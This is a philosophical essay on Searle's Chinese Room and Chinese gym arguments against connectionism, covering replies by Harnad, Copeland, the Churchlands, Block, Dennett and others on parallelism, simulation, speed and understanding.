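Searle regards the problem of other minds as a general sceptical puzzle that cognitive science can ignore. He thinks cognitive scientists can start from the fact that people have minds and rocks do not, just as physicists can start without proving that the external world exists. In 1980 he gave much the same answer to what he called the other minds reply, which says that we credit other people with understanding only because of their behaviour, so we must also credit a computer that behaves the same way. Searle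 said his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that what we attribute couldn't be just computation and the right output, because those can occur without understanding.

In his response printed with Searle's paper, Harnad says that nothing about semantics is obvious, and that the argument must be more than the claim that syntax plainly cannot produce meaning. He adds that the man's testimony is relevant and credible only if meaning is conscious.

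Harnad seems to be right about where the evidence comes from. In his 1990 address, Searle calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. But these are separate claims, since being square isn't the same as having four sides, yet is sufficient for it. So Axiom 3 still needs support from the Chinese Room, which provides it only if we believe the man when he says he understands nothing.

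If Harnad is right, the connectionist's second premise is true, but the man can still testify about any network whose understanding is supposed to come from computation alone. If Searle is right, the second premise is false. The man is then only an illustration, and a network with nobody in it would still have the gap between syntax and semantics. So on either view, the lack of a homunculus does not protect a purely computational network from the argument.

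If a network did something more than compute, Searle might not be able to check whether it understands by carrying out its computations himself. That wouldn't be evidence that it understood anything. We would have to judge it from the outside, as we judge animals and other people.

### Leibniz's mill and Cole's conscious neurons

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) made an older argument about a machine with nobody inside who could say whether they understood. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a person could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would see only parts pushing against one another, and nothing that explained perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a visitor to an enlarged brain would see nothing that explained perception either. Searle thinks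 that brains are machines and that they think, so he can't use the visitor's failure to find perception as evidence that a machine doesn't think.

Searle's man is better placed than Leibniz's visitor, because he reports on his own understanding and not on what he can see of someone else's. David Cole, who also defends the virtual mind reply, attacked this kind of report in 1984. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of what happens to it, noticing when neurotransmitters wash over it, feeling itself fire, and squirting chemicals at its neighbours. Cole thinks these neurons would find it implausible that their activity added up to a mind with abilities none of them had. They would be wrong, since together they produce Cole, who understands English. Even if every neuron thought only in Chinese, Cole would still understand English and no Chinese.

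The example suggests that a system's parts, conscious or not, are a poor guide to what the whole can do. It also counts against the connectionist's argument. If adding agents to Cole's brain wouldn't take away his understanding of English, there is no obvious reason why leaving agents out of a network should give it an understanding of Chinese.

Cole's example has two limits. First, we know that his neurons are mistaken because we already know that he understands English, but nobody knows whether a network that answers questions in Chinese understands them. Second, each neuron is only a small part of Cole, so Harnad can dismiss a single neuron's opinion and still trust a man who has memorised the whole program. The example is therefore most damaging to the original room, where the man is only a part of the system.

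### Searle's charge against computational theories

Searle accuses his opponents of relying on a homunculus themselves. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, the homunculus fallacy is to explain our mental processes by tacitly assuming a little man in our heads. In the 1990 address, Searle uses the example of David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system turns a flat array on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world. He asks who is reading the description.

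The charge rests on Searle's claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. But the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn said that pigeons could carry out a computation if someone trained them to peck in the right order. Searle argues that a computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. He compares being a computer to being a chair. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they function as chairs only for someone who uses them that way. An office computer has users to interpret its states, whereas a brain has none, unless we imagine a little man inside it.

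Searle says this is a different argument from the Chinese Room, and that he should have seen it ten years earlier. The Chinese Room was meant to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he had assumed that a computer's syntax was a fact about the machine itself. The philosopher John Preston explains how the new argument leads to the old conclusion. What a thought is about does not depend on an observer, but what a machine computes does, so computation can't be enough to give a thought its content.

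This argument doesn't need a man in a room, and it seems to apply to networks too. Suppose someone builds a small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, using a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. To someone who reads low as 1 and high as 0, the same circuit outputs 1 when the two inputs are the *same*. The circuit hasn't changed, so which function it computes depends on who is interpreting it.

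But the circuit's output voltage is high when the two input voltages differ and low when they match, whether or not anyone looks at it. Searle accepts that we can discover patterns like this in nature. He denies only that a pattern is a computation before someone interprets it. A connectionist can concede the word "computation" and rely instead on Haugeland's proposal that a mind needs the right pattern of causes, which Searle's claim about observers doesn't refute.

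Searle also claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it matches the program's structure. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, replies that we should consider how a system's parts are disposed to affect one another over time, not just the state of a wall at one moment. A referee suggested to Endicott that a system may have states that match a program without running it, since running it also requires the right causes. Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks computation would still need an interpreter.

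### Dennett's ever simpler homunculi

Daniel Dennett's answer to the homunculus fallacy is that a theory may include inner agents as long as it then replaces them with simpler ones. Searle explains the idea with a computer that multiplies six by eight. The homunculus at the top, who can multiply, is really a team of stupider ones who can't multiply but can add six to itself seven times. They depend on others who can only convert numbers to binary or follow simple rules for binary symbols. The homunculi at the bottom can only switch between zero and one, and a simple switch can replace each of them.

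Searle objects that even the switch needs someone to treat its two positions as zero and one. He says Dennett's followers already admit that the multiplication exists only for an observer, and should admit the same about the zeros and ones. Endicott answers that most of them don't admit this about the multiplication. They think the higher levels are as real as the lower ones they depend on, and John Haugeland wrote that a level far above the bits may be the only one that matters.

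Dennett and Searle are partly answering different questions, as Searle says. Dennett successfully explains how something clever can consist entirely of stupid parts. His explanation also shows that Searle's room is odd in using a person to do work that a switch could do. The man has to understand English to read the rules, but the processor he replaces understands nothing. Searle wants to know what makes the parts' states *symbols*, and breaking the parts into smaller ones doesn't explain that.

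A connectionist network starts near the bottom of Dennett's hierarchy because its units are so simple. But a theorist can still bring a homunculus back by calling a pattern of activity a "description" without explaining what makes it one. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2013), Dennett had expected the hierarchy in the brain to end with neurons that were simple switches, but now thinks he badly underestimated them. His method can continue inside the cell, but a neuron is then much less like a connectionist unit than it once seemed.

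### Searle's defence of connectionism

Searle's dislike of inner rule-followers led him to speak in favour of networks. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he criticises theories that explain abilities such as language learning by unconscious rules that nobody could become aware of. People in Britain drive on the left because they follow a rule, but nobody thinks we fail to see infrared light because our eyes follow a rule against it. Our eyes simply work that way. Searle thinks the same is true of the supposed rules of universal grammar, the principles Noam Chomsky believes children are born with.

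He blames such theories on the mistaken assumption that if a system's input and output are meaningful, everything in between must be meaningful too. He writes that some connectionist models show how a system could get from one to the other "without any rules, principles, inferences" or other meaningful steps. He says he has "quite inadvertently" arrived at a defence, if that is the right word, of connectionism. The existing models may all be wrong, he adds, but at least they are not all obviously false or incoherent.

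This passage is compatible with the *Scientific American* article, although Endicott compares the two and says that Searle's position on connectionism "appears to have changed". In the book, Searle praises networks as possible models of how a brain connects one meaningful state to another, and he had never objected to computer models of the brain. In his 1993 paper, he still holds that the Chinese Room refutes any claim that computation gives a network a mind.

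The praise also applies only where the input and output already have meaning. A question and its answer both have meaning for a Chinese speaker, and a network might explain how the speaker gets from one to the other. The characters in Searle's room have only derived meaning. Replacing the man with a network would remove the rule-follower, but the characters would still need to mean something to the network.

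## The Chinese gym

Searle's Chinese gym is a version of the Chinese Room that works like a connectionist network. In *Scientific American*, he imagines a hall full of men who speak only English and who together carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. With the right adjustments, the hall could answer questions in Chinese, but Searle says that the system as a whole would have no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

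Searle doesn't explain how the men would simulate the network, but Copeland suggests a method that uses plastic tokens. When a man's unit fires, he hands tokens to other men. The number of tokens represents the weight of the connection, and their colour represents its sign, green for positive and red for negative. Each man has a list of who gets how many.

Five players could run the small network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on. A player stands up to show that his unit has fired.

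| Player | Stands up if | Then hands out |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | the organiser tells him to | one green token to A and one to B |
| Input 2 | the organiser tells him to | one green token to A and one to B |
| A | he has at least one green token | one green token to the output player |
| B | he has at least two green tokens | one red token to the output player |
| Output | he has more green tokens than red | nothing |

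If the organiser tells both input players to stand, the output player gets a green token from A and a red one from B. These cancel out, so he stays seated. None of the five needs to know what the game is for.

Someone trains the gym by shouting out changes to the lists. Without modification, Copeland's scheme works only for units that are either on or off. With graded activations, each player would also have to multiply every weight by his own activation before counting out the tokens.

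In the original room, one man does everything using a single rule book, whereas the gym's players work at the same time and what the gym can do depends on all their lists together. Searle thinks this difference does not affect his argument.

### Earlier machines made of people

The idea of a machine made of people was almost thirty years old by then. In Dneprov's story *The Game* (1961), a Soviet professor arranges 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium, where they spend four hours doing sums with binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day, he reveals that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows, into Russian. One delegation served as the memory, another held the rules of grammar, and a third was the dictionary.

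The professor takes this to prove that machines can't think. A young mathematician objects that he and the others were acting as switches or neurons, and that nobody has ever said a single neuron has thoughts. The professor asks whether the air in the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts", and the mathematician sits down. Searle and the Churchlands had much the same argument in 1990.

The mathematicians, however, played the parts of the Ural, a serial Soviet computer, rather than a network. When one bored student left early, the last word of the translation came out as gibberish. Churchland and Churchland point out that a large parallel network can lose quite a few connections with hardly any effect on what it does, so a gym running one would probably be little affected by the student's departure.

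Two similar thought experiments from the 1970s targeted functionalism, the view that something's causal role makes it a mental state, whatever it is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett reported that Lawrence Davis presented one of them at MIT in 1974. Davis replaced the parts of a nervous system with telephone lines and offices full of staff, perhaps inside a giant robot. If the staff's work meets a functionalist's conditions for pain, the functionalist has to say that the robot is in pain, even if the people inside are calmly doing their jobs.

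The best-known example is the nation of China, from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block imagines the Chinese government persuading a billion citizens to operate an artificial body for an hour. They have two-way radios, and satellites display a letter that everyone can see. Each citizen has one small task. One citizen, for example, waits until the letter is G and a certain input arrives, then sends a certain output and changes the letter to M.

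In Block's own text, each citizen carries out one entry in a table of the system's possible states and inputs, so the nation of China isn't a connectionist network, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the citizens as phoning one another in the pattern of firing neurons. Block also asks mainly whether the system would *feel* anything. He could doubt that it would feel anything and still defend the systems reply to Searle, which is about understanding.

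### From the players to the network

Copeland finds two separate inferences in the argument from the gym:

1. No player in the gym understands Chinese.
2. Therefore the gym as a whole does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore the network that the gym imitates does not understand Chinese.

The step from 1 to 2 repeats the mistake that Copeland found in Searle's original room argument, which drew a conclusion about the whole from a fact about a part. In a 2002 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland calls the fallacy "even more glaring here than in the original version". The man in the room at least carries out every step of the program himself, whereas a player in the gym does the work of only one unit. Searle can't easily repair the argument as he did with the room, by having one man memorise everything, because a man who did all the players' work in his head would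 do it one step at a time, and the example would no longer involve a gym full of people working at once.

Searle may not have intended this inference. In 1993, he wrote that Harnad had missed the point of the gym by taking it as an answer to the systems reply. If Searle didn't intend the inference, line 2 has to rest on his general principle that syntax isn't enough for semantics, and the gym illustrates that principle without giving a new reason to believe it.

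Copeland argues that even if line 2 is true, line 3 doesn't follow from it. Copeland expects many people to agree that a hall full of token-passers isn't the kind of thing that could understand Chinese. But the hall is a simulation of a network, and Searle often warns that a simulation may lack what the original has. In Searle's own example, a computer simulation of burning petrol won't move a car, yet nobody concludes that petrol won't move one either. Inferring line 3 from line 2 would be the same mistake. The original room avoids this problem because the man actually manipulates symbols according to a program, rather than simulating something that does.

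Searle could reply that he is arguing only against people who think a network understands Chinese *because of what it computes*. They have to accept that anything else carrying out the same computation would understand Chinese too, so a gym that carried it out without understanding Chinese would prove them wrong. Copeland agrees that this would follow if the gym simulated the network exactly enough, because simulating a computation exactly means performing it, but he denies that the gym could simulate it that exactly.

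### How many players?

Churchland and Churchland found the Chinese gym a less convincing argument than the Chinese room. They argued that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so the players' ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that the gym as a whole doesn't understand it.

Churchland and Churchland also worked out how many people a fair copy of a brain would need. They allow one person for each neuron, plus a "fleet-footed child" for each connection. They put the number of neurons at $10^{11}$, with an average of over $10^3$ connections each, so the number of children is at least

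$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} = 10^{14}$$

They say this would take the populations of over 10,000 Earths. The world had about 5.3 billion people in 1990, and $10^{14}$ divided by 5.3 billion is about 19,000, so their figure is correct but rather low.

Nearly all of these people are children carrying messages. Copeland's players deliver their own tokens, so his version would need only the $10^{11}$ people who stand for neurons. That is the population of about 19 Earths, though each player would have to make a thousand deliveries whenever his unit fired.

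An artificial network that can handle Chinese may also be much smaller than a brain. Hinton thought a few billion weights were enough for moderately good translation. With one child for each weight, a network with three billion weights would need fewer people than were alive in 1990, although the largest language models today have far more weights. There are therefore too few people for a gym that copies a brain, but there may be enough for one that runs a smaller network capable of handling Chinese.

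Churchland and Churchland's case doesn't depend on the gym being impractical. They think that if someone did assemble enough people and copied all the pathways of a human brain, the result might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain". In that case, they say, we should assume that it would think, given the right inputs, unless we had reason to believe otherwise. They admit that it might not think, because their theory of how brains work could be wrong.

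Slowness would also be a poor reason to deny that the gym had a mind. Block considers the same objection to his nation of China. He imagines that we meet creatures who seem almost lifeless until we watch them in time-lapse films, which show them talking to one another. They can make sense of us only in greatly slowed films. Block sees no reason why this difference in speed should affect whether they have minds.

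People disagree about whether a gym on this scale could understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would certainly know Chinese, and might be conscious as a group. The physicist Roger Penrose imagines a gym the size of India and finds it very implausible that understanding could exist there without affecting any participant's consciousness.

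Searle concedes to the Churchlands that it is "of course, a possibility" for a big enough gym to have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity. But he thinks this "has nothing to do with computation", because a serial machine can do any computation that a parallel one can. If the gym understood Chinese and a serial machine doing the same computation didn't, the gym's understanding would have to come from something other than the computation.

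This reply defends Searle's view of computation, but it weakens the gym as an argument. If a large gym might have mental features that none of its players has, then the players' ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the gym fails to understand it. Searle needs the equivalence of serial and parallel machines to show that computation wouldn't be the reason for those features, and he can argue for that equivalence without mentioning a gym.

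### Cocaine in the gym

Three years later, Searle was more dismissive, writing that nothing in the gym could constitute or cause mental states. This is compatible with his earlier statement if the earlier one is about what is logically possible and the later one is about what biology makes likely. He supported the later one with an example from the study of drugs.

According to Searle, cocaine affects the brain partly by hindering synapses from reabsorbing norepinephrine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. In his gym, messenger boys represent the norepinephrine molecules and desks represent the receptors. "Wicked witches" represent the cocaine and push the boys away from the desks, so the boys wander about the floor. Searle allows the imitation to be as precise as anyone likes. He then asks whether the gym as a whole would feel a cocaine high, or whether his opponents would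 just ask for a bigger gym.

In his printed response, Harnad calls the example a red herring, because networks are meant to model how the brain normally works, not how it responds to drugs. But cocaine acts by changing the brain's normal signals, so a good model of those signals ought to help explain its effects. Searle's example is weak for a different reason, because his gym contains too little of the brain. Nobody would expect a few synapses in a dish to feel high if someone added cocaine. Anyone who thinks the feeling depends on the brain's organisation will think it depends on what the altered signals do elsewhere in the brain, so a fair test would need a gym big enough to include the rest of it.

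Harnad also complains that the gym is a caricature rather than an argument. Searle can't imagine how a gym full of boys could think, but Harnad says he can't imagine how a lump of neurons could either. No player is the whole system, so nobody can report from the inside that the system understands nothing, and nobody can tell from the outside. Harnad therefore accepts the systems reply for the gym, though he rejects it for a man who has memorised the whole program.

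Block still gives a reason to treat brains and crowds differently. He admits that "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is no more plausible as a seat of feeling than a group of little men. However, we know that we have both brains and feelings, so we can disregard the implausibility for brains, but we have no such knowledge about crowds. Block adds that a system designed to mimic us would scream and wince whether or not it was in pain, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it feels anything. These points justify doubt that the gym has a mind, but not Searle's confidence that nothing in it could produce one.

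### Copeland's dilemma

The argument against a network that understands by computing works only if the gym imitates the network exactly. Copeland thinks this leaves Searle with a dilemma. A gym that people could really run would only roughly imitate any network that can converse in Chinese, so its failure to understand would show nothing about the network. In an exact gym, the players may have to act out as many as $10^{15}$ connections, ten times the Churchlands' figure. Copeland thinks a world where people could do this would be so unlike ours that he has no firm intuitions about it, except that we should expect strange things to happen there.

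People who feel sure that the gym wouldn't understand Chinese are picturing ordinary people in an ordinary hall. Searle can stipulate that the gym is exact, since this is a thought experiment, but then he can't assume that they would still feel sure.

Damper has a similar worry about the Chinese Room itself, because Searle claims to know what it would be like to run the whole program, which no human being has come close to doing. He cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who thought that imaginary cases are useful in physics but can mislead us about the mind when they take us too far from reality. When Einstein asked what he would see if he rode on a beam of light, he could use well-established physical theories to guide his answer. We have no comparable theory for predicting what would happen if $10^{14}$ people acted out a brain.

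One of Block's own examples shows how much our judgment about whether a crowd has a mind depends on the details. He imagines creatures far smaller than electrons, who build spaceships and fly them so that they behave exactly like our elementary particles. You settle in their part of the universe, and after a few years of eating and breathing there, your body consists mainly of these ships. Block thinks you would still think and feel pain, because your synapses would work as they always had. This crowd is vastly larger than any that could fit in a gym, yet it seems obvious that there is a mind.

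Searle could agree with Block about the spaceships, because they reproduce the chemistry of neurons, while the players in the gym reproduce only the signals. Whether the chemistry matters depends on how brains produce minds, which we can't learn by imagining more crowds.

The dilemma is weaker against gyms that imitate smaller networks. Five people can run the "exactly one" network perfectly, but nobody thinks that network understands anything. A gym for a network with three billion weights would be an enormous undertaking, but it wouldn't obviously require a different world. Block thought it was not at all obvious that his system of a billion people with radios was physically impossible. If people could run such a gym exactly, Searle would avoid Copeland's dilemma, but he would still have to show that the whole gym didn't understand Chinese.

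The gym shows that many people can work in parallel, with nobody in charge, and the work can still be purely formal for each of them. So a connectionist can't cite parallel processing alone as the reason a network would understand Chinese. To argue that the whole network understands nothing, Searle has to replace the crowd with one man who computes everything the network computes and can say whether he understands Chinese. At one connection a second, a single pass through $10^{14}$ connections would take him about three million years.

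## Simulating a network one step at a time

In the same article as the Chinese gym, Searle gives a second argument against connectionism, which needs only one man. He goes back to the original room and works through a whole network by himself, one sum after another:

1. A serial machine, which does one thing at a time, can carry out any computation that a parallel machine can.
2. The man in the room can carry out any computation that a serial machine can.
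3. The man does not come to understand Chinese solely by carrying out the computation.
4. Therefore a parallel machine does not come to understand Chinese solely by carrying it out.

Connectionists could hardly dismiss the first premise, since most of them tested their networks on serial machines. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, accepts it while defending connectionism against Searle. He says that either kind of machine can do whatever the other can, and that a connectionist model is still connectionist when it runs on a serial computer. Searle doesn't argue for the second premise and only says what follows if the man is "computationally equivalent to both" machines. The third premise is his original conclusion about the Chinese Room.

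### Updating the units in turn

In a serial simulation, the man computes a network's states one unit at a time. This is easy when signals travel only forwards. In the small network that detects when exactly one input is on, he can work out units A and B in either order, because neither affects the other, and then work out the output unit.

Many networks contain loops, and the man has to be more careful when simulating these. Suppose two units copy each other, so that at every step each takes the activation the other had at the previous step. Unit 1 starts on and unit 2 starts off, written (1, 0). The man writes both activations on a sheet of paper and overwrites them one at a time, beginning with unit 1.

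| Step | Both units update at once | The man overwrites unit 1, then unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the network, the units swap activations forever. On his sheet, the man first replaces unit 1's value of 1 with unit 2's 0. When he comes to unit 2, he has already overwritten the 1 it should have copied, so he gets (0, 0). Starting with unit 2 would give him (1, 1), which is also wrong.

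A second sheet solves the problem. The man reads the old activations from the first sheet, writes the new ones on the second, and leaves the first alone until the second is complete. If $a_j(t)$ is the activation of unit $j$ at step $t$, and $f$ is the rule that turns a unit's total input into its activation, he computes

$$a_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j(t)\Big)$$

Every value on the right comes from the previous step, so he can update the units in any order. Only a completed sheet represents a state of the network, and it is exactly the state the network would have reached.

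Some networks also involve chance. Copeland describes units that may or may not fire when their input exceeds the threshold. The further the input exceeds it, the more likely the unit is to fire. This randomness helps the network escape poor solutions in which it would otherwise get stuck. The man could imitate it by throwing dice. His results wouldn't match any particular run of the network, but he would be as likely as the network to produce each possible run.

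### The labour, and whether speed matters

A language model produces its text in fragments, many of them shorter than a word. For each fragment, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about

$$2 \times 7 \times 10^{10} = 1.4 \times 10^{11}$$

operations per fragment. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would take some 4,400 years to produce a single fragment. A reply of twenty fragments would take him nearly 90,000 years. In 1992, Chalmers mentioned an objection that one exchange with the room might take "days, months or years", which was far too low for a model of this size.

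A network simulated by hand may run too slowly to understand a language. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act can't look after itself. He quotes Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need about 32 million years to do what the brain does in one second.

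Dennett uses *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world, to illustrate how doing things in turn takes longer. A critic had objected that such beings couldn't have complex brains, since in two dimensions even five things can't all be wired to one another without wires crossing. Dennett answers that the signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. The Flatlanders' brains could then be as richly connected as ours, only slower. Similarly, a serial machine can simulate a parallel one by doing its steps in turn, but more slowly.

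Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world. For this reason, Dennett says, we may call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one. The right program also has to run fast enough for its task. Software for shooting down missiles would be useless if it ran a thousand times too slowly to intercept any.

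If Dennett is right, the man may fail to understand Chinese because he is slow, and a fast machine running the same program might succeed. But Dennett also says that only *relative* speed matters, so slowing down the outside world would work as well as speeding up the machine. The man's outside world consists of notes that people pass into the room, and Searle can slow it down by having those people wait 90,000 years for each answer. Dennett's argument is therefore stronger against a slow robot than against a slow system that only exchanges written messages.

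The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett and thinks a system's extreme slowness would not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. As the encyclopedia points out, Searle's argument is about understanding, not quick-wittedness. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

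The psychologist Steven Pinker also thinks speed is the key, but for a different reason. He takes up an example from the Churchlands, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Pinker says the person is waving the magnet too slowly for us to see the waves as light, and that Searle has likewise slowed the computation until we no longer see it as understanding. The waves from a slow magnet are still electromagnetic, so if the comparison holds, the slow room may have what a fast mind has without our recognising it. This supports Maudlin more than Dennett, because it implies that slowness can mislead us about whether something has a mind but doesn't prevent it from having one.

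Speed doesn't distinguish networks from serial computers. A serial processor is far faster than a gym full of people working in parallel. Dennett's doubts about serial machines were practical. He thought they would be too slow for tasks such as pattern recognition, even if their signals travelled at the speed of light. He was also willing to bet that anything as clever as the robot C-3PO in *Star Wars* would have an organic brain controlling it. Chatbots now reply within seconds, so digital hardware is fast enough for conversation, though a robot may need more speed.

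### The same answers, the same states or the same timing

Searle says the man is computationally equivalent to a parallel machine, but two systems can be equivalent in more than one way. The table also includes identical timing, which goes beyond computational equivalence.

| What is the same | What this requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The function | The same inputs always lead to the same outputs | The small "exactly one" network and a stored-program computer that adds the two inputs |
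| The sequence of states | The activations also match at every step | Two physical units that copy each other and the man with two sheets of paper |
| The physical timing | The units also change at the same moments and speeds | Two identical physical networks running side by side |

Computing the same function is a weak condition, because a gigantic table that paired every possible Chinese question with an answer could meet it just by looking things up. According to Copeland, some writers have wrongly supposed that the rule book in Searle's room is such a table. Searle never says so, and Schank's program did not work that way. Someone who thinks that understanding depends on *how* a system reaches its answers will not find it relevant that a serial machine can reach the same answers in a different way.

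Searle's argument therefore needs more than his remark that serial machines can compute any *function* that parallel ones can. A few paragraphs later, he claims more strongly that any *computation* done in parallel can also be done in serial. The example of the man with two sheets supports this stronger claim, because the man passes through all the network's states in the right order.

In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability* (2007), Mark Sprevak argues that Searle is wrong to assume that the room can run any *program*, and that the Church–Turing thesis does not justify this assumption. The thesis is that a Turing machine, a very simple serial computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a step-by-step procedure. Sprevak concludes that, for all Searle has shown, understanding might still consist in running a program.

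Between one state of the network and the next, the man looks up weights, carries digits and keeps track of which units he has updated, none of which the network does. If these extra steps don't count as part of the computation, he has run the network's computation; if they do, he has run a different program that keeps a record of the network's states. A connectionist who says they count would have to explain why they matter to understanding, and would also have to apply the same standard to networks run on ordinary computers, since those computers do similar bookkeeping.

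The man doesn't reproduce the network's timing. He changes one unit at a time, and he takes millennia over changes that should take a fraction of a second. Searle thinks this is "irrelevant to the purely computational aspects of the process". That is true if a computation is just a sequence of states. But timing may still matter to understanding, which may depend on more than computation, as Searle himself believes.

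### Harnad's three rooms

Harnad makes the argument more precise in a 1993 article, which Searle replied to the same year. He begins by distinguishing three things that people may mean by "neural network."

A network may be a simulation, an ordinary program that people can interpret as a network. Harnad says that most of the networks in the literature were like this, and that some of their learning rules need not involve a network. Because a simulated network is itself a symbol-manipulating program, it has no abilities beyond those of such programs.

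A symbol-manipulating program can also run on a network of physical units. Researchers had shown how to build a Turing machine out of units and connections. But if the program is what produces understanding, it makes no difference whether it runs on such a network or on an ordinary chip.

Finally, a network's abilities may depend essentially on physical units that are connected and work in parallel. Harnad thinks only such a network would be a real alternative to symbol manipulation.

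He then imagines three rooms that can each converse in Chinese as well as a native speaker. The first contains a network of physical units working in parallel. The second contains a computer that simulates the network state by state. In the third, Searle does the same simulation by hand. Searle doesn't understand Chinese, so the computer doesn't understand it merely by running the simulation. The computer goes through the same states as the physical network, so the physical network doesn't understand Chinese merely by going through them.

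This reasoning assumes that equivalence is *transitive*, meaning that if the network is equivalent to the computer and the computer to Searle, then the network is equivalent to Searle. This holds for exact equivalence but not for approximate equivalence. Suppose we call two systems equivalent when their activations never differ by more than 0.01. The network could then be equivalent to the computer, and the computer to Searle, even though the network and Searle differed by 0.02. Harnad avoids this problem by stipulating that the states match one for one.

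Transitivity shows only that the three rooms must be alike in anything that depends on computation alone. They still differ in weight and in how much electricity they use. Harnad accepts that someone with an independent reason to think parallelism is essential to the mind could say that only the first room understands Chinese. Without such a reason, he thinks, the claim would be as arbitrary as saying that only silicon can understand.

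He is right that the connectionist needs a reason to think parallelism matters, but the lack of one is not evidence that it doesn't. So the example can refute the claim that the physical network understands Chinese because of its computational states, without showing that the network doesn't understand Chinese.

In his reply, Searle endorses the example and asks what makes two networks the same. If their computational properties do, a Turing machine can duplicate those properties, and the Chinese Room argument applies. If the electrical and chemical features of their parts do, neurobiologists would have to find out whether those features give a network the brain's causal powers.

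### Copeland's objection

Copeland reconstructs the argument in a stronger form. Suppose someone claims that a certain network understands Chinese. A serial computer can simulate the network, and the man can simulate the computer, so he can simulate the network too. Doing this doesn't enable him to understand Chinese, so the network doesn't understand Chinese either.

Copeland objects again to inferring from the man's ignorance that the whole system is ignorant. But the argument also repeats the second mistake that he found in the gym, which would remain even if nothing in the room understood Chinese. Searle himself insists that a simulation need not have the powers of the thing it simulates. Nobody expects to get wet, he says, in a pool of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules. Searle therefore rejects this form of argument:

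- S is a simulation of X.
- X can do a certain thing.
- Therefore S can do it.

Copeland points out that the argument against networks has a closely related form:

- S is a simulation of X.
- S cannot do a certain thing.
- Therefore X cannot do it.

To get from one argument to the other, we swap the conclusion with the second premise and negate both, which logicians call contraposition. This never makes an invalid argument valid, because any case that refutes the original also refutes the new version. For example, a real stomach can digest pizza, but a simulation of it can't. It would be a mistake to infer that the simulation can digest pizza because the stomach can, or that the stomach can't because the simulation can't.

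This is a good objection to the argument as Copeland states it, but Copeland's version leaves out a qualification in Searle's own conclusion. Searle says that if the man doesn't understand Chinese "solely by virtue of doing the computations", then neither do the machines. He is arguing against people who think the computation is enough for understanding.

Some simulations do what the thing they simulate does. An accurate enough simulation of a pocket calculator works out sums as well as the calculator, because working out sums is computation, but a simulated storm leaves everyone dry because real storms don't make people wet by computing anything. Searle's opponents think understanding is like working out sums, so they should expect an exact simulation of a system that understands to understand too.

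Copeland accepts this, as he did for an exact gym. So if the man's simulation is exact, the objection doesn't save the claim that computation is enough for understanding, but it still succeeds against anyone who uses the argument to show that no network could understand Chinese.

Copeland reads the argument in that broader way. He thinks Searle underestimates it, and that if it worked, it would show that no connectionist network is capable of cognition, whether or not strong AI is true. But Searle can't want so broad a conclusion, because he says that someone who built a network that was the same as his brain, molecule for molecule, would have duplicated a brain and not merely simulated one.

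Even with this defence, Searle still has to show that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either. He also has to show that the man's simulation is exact.

Copeland doubted that a gym full of people could simulate a network exactly, because it would need so many of them. One man needs only time and paper, and he can reproduce every number in a digital network. Its weights and activations have a limited number of digits, so he can copy them all, provided he rounds his results in the same way and adds numbers in the same order. The order matters because rounding can change the sum. If he keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If he adds the two small numbers first, he gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A network whose activations vary continuously would be harder to copy.

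### Networks beyond the reach of a serial machine

Whether a serial machine can do everything a network can depends on the kind of network. Mathematicians have worked out which kinds it can match, at least for networks with a fixed number of units.

If every unit is either on or off, a network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ states, so a network with ten units has at most 1,024. Such a network is a *finite automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as its input arrives, and a serial machine can easily simulate it.

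Networks with graded activations can do more, because one activation may act as a memory by holding a long string of digits. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that networks whose weights are rational numbers can simulate every Turing machine. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can itself simulate any other. A Turing machine can also simulate these networks, since it only has to add and multiply rational numbers. The man could do the same with enough paper, so Searle's premise holds here too.

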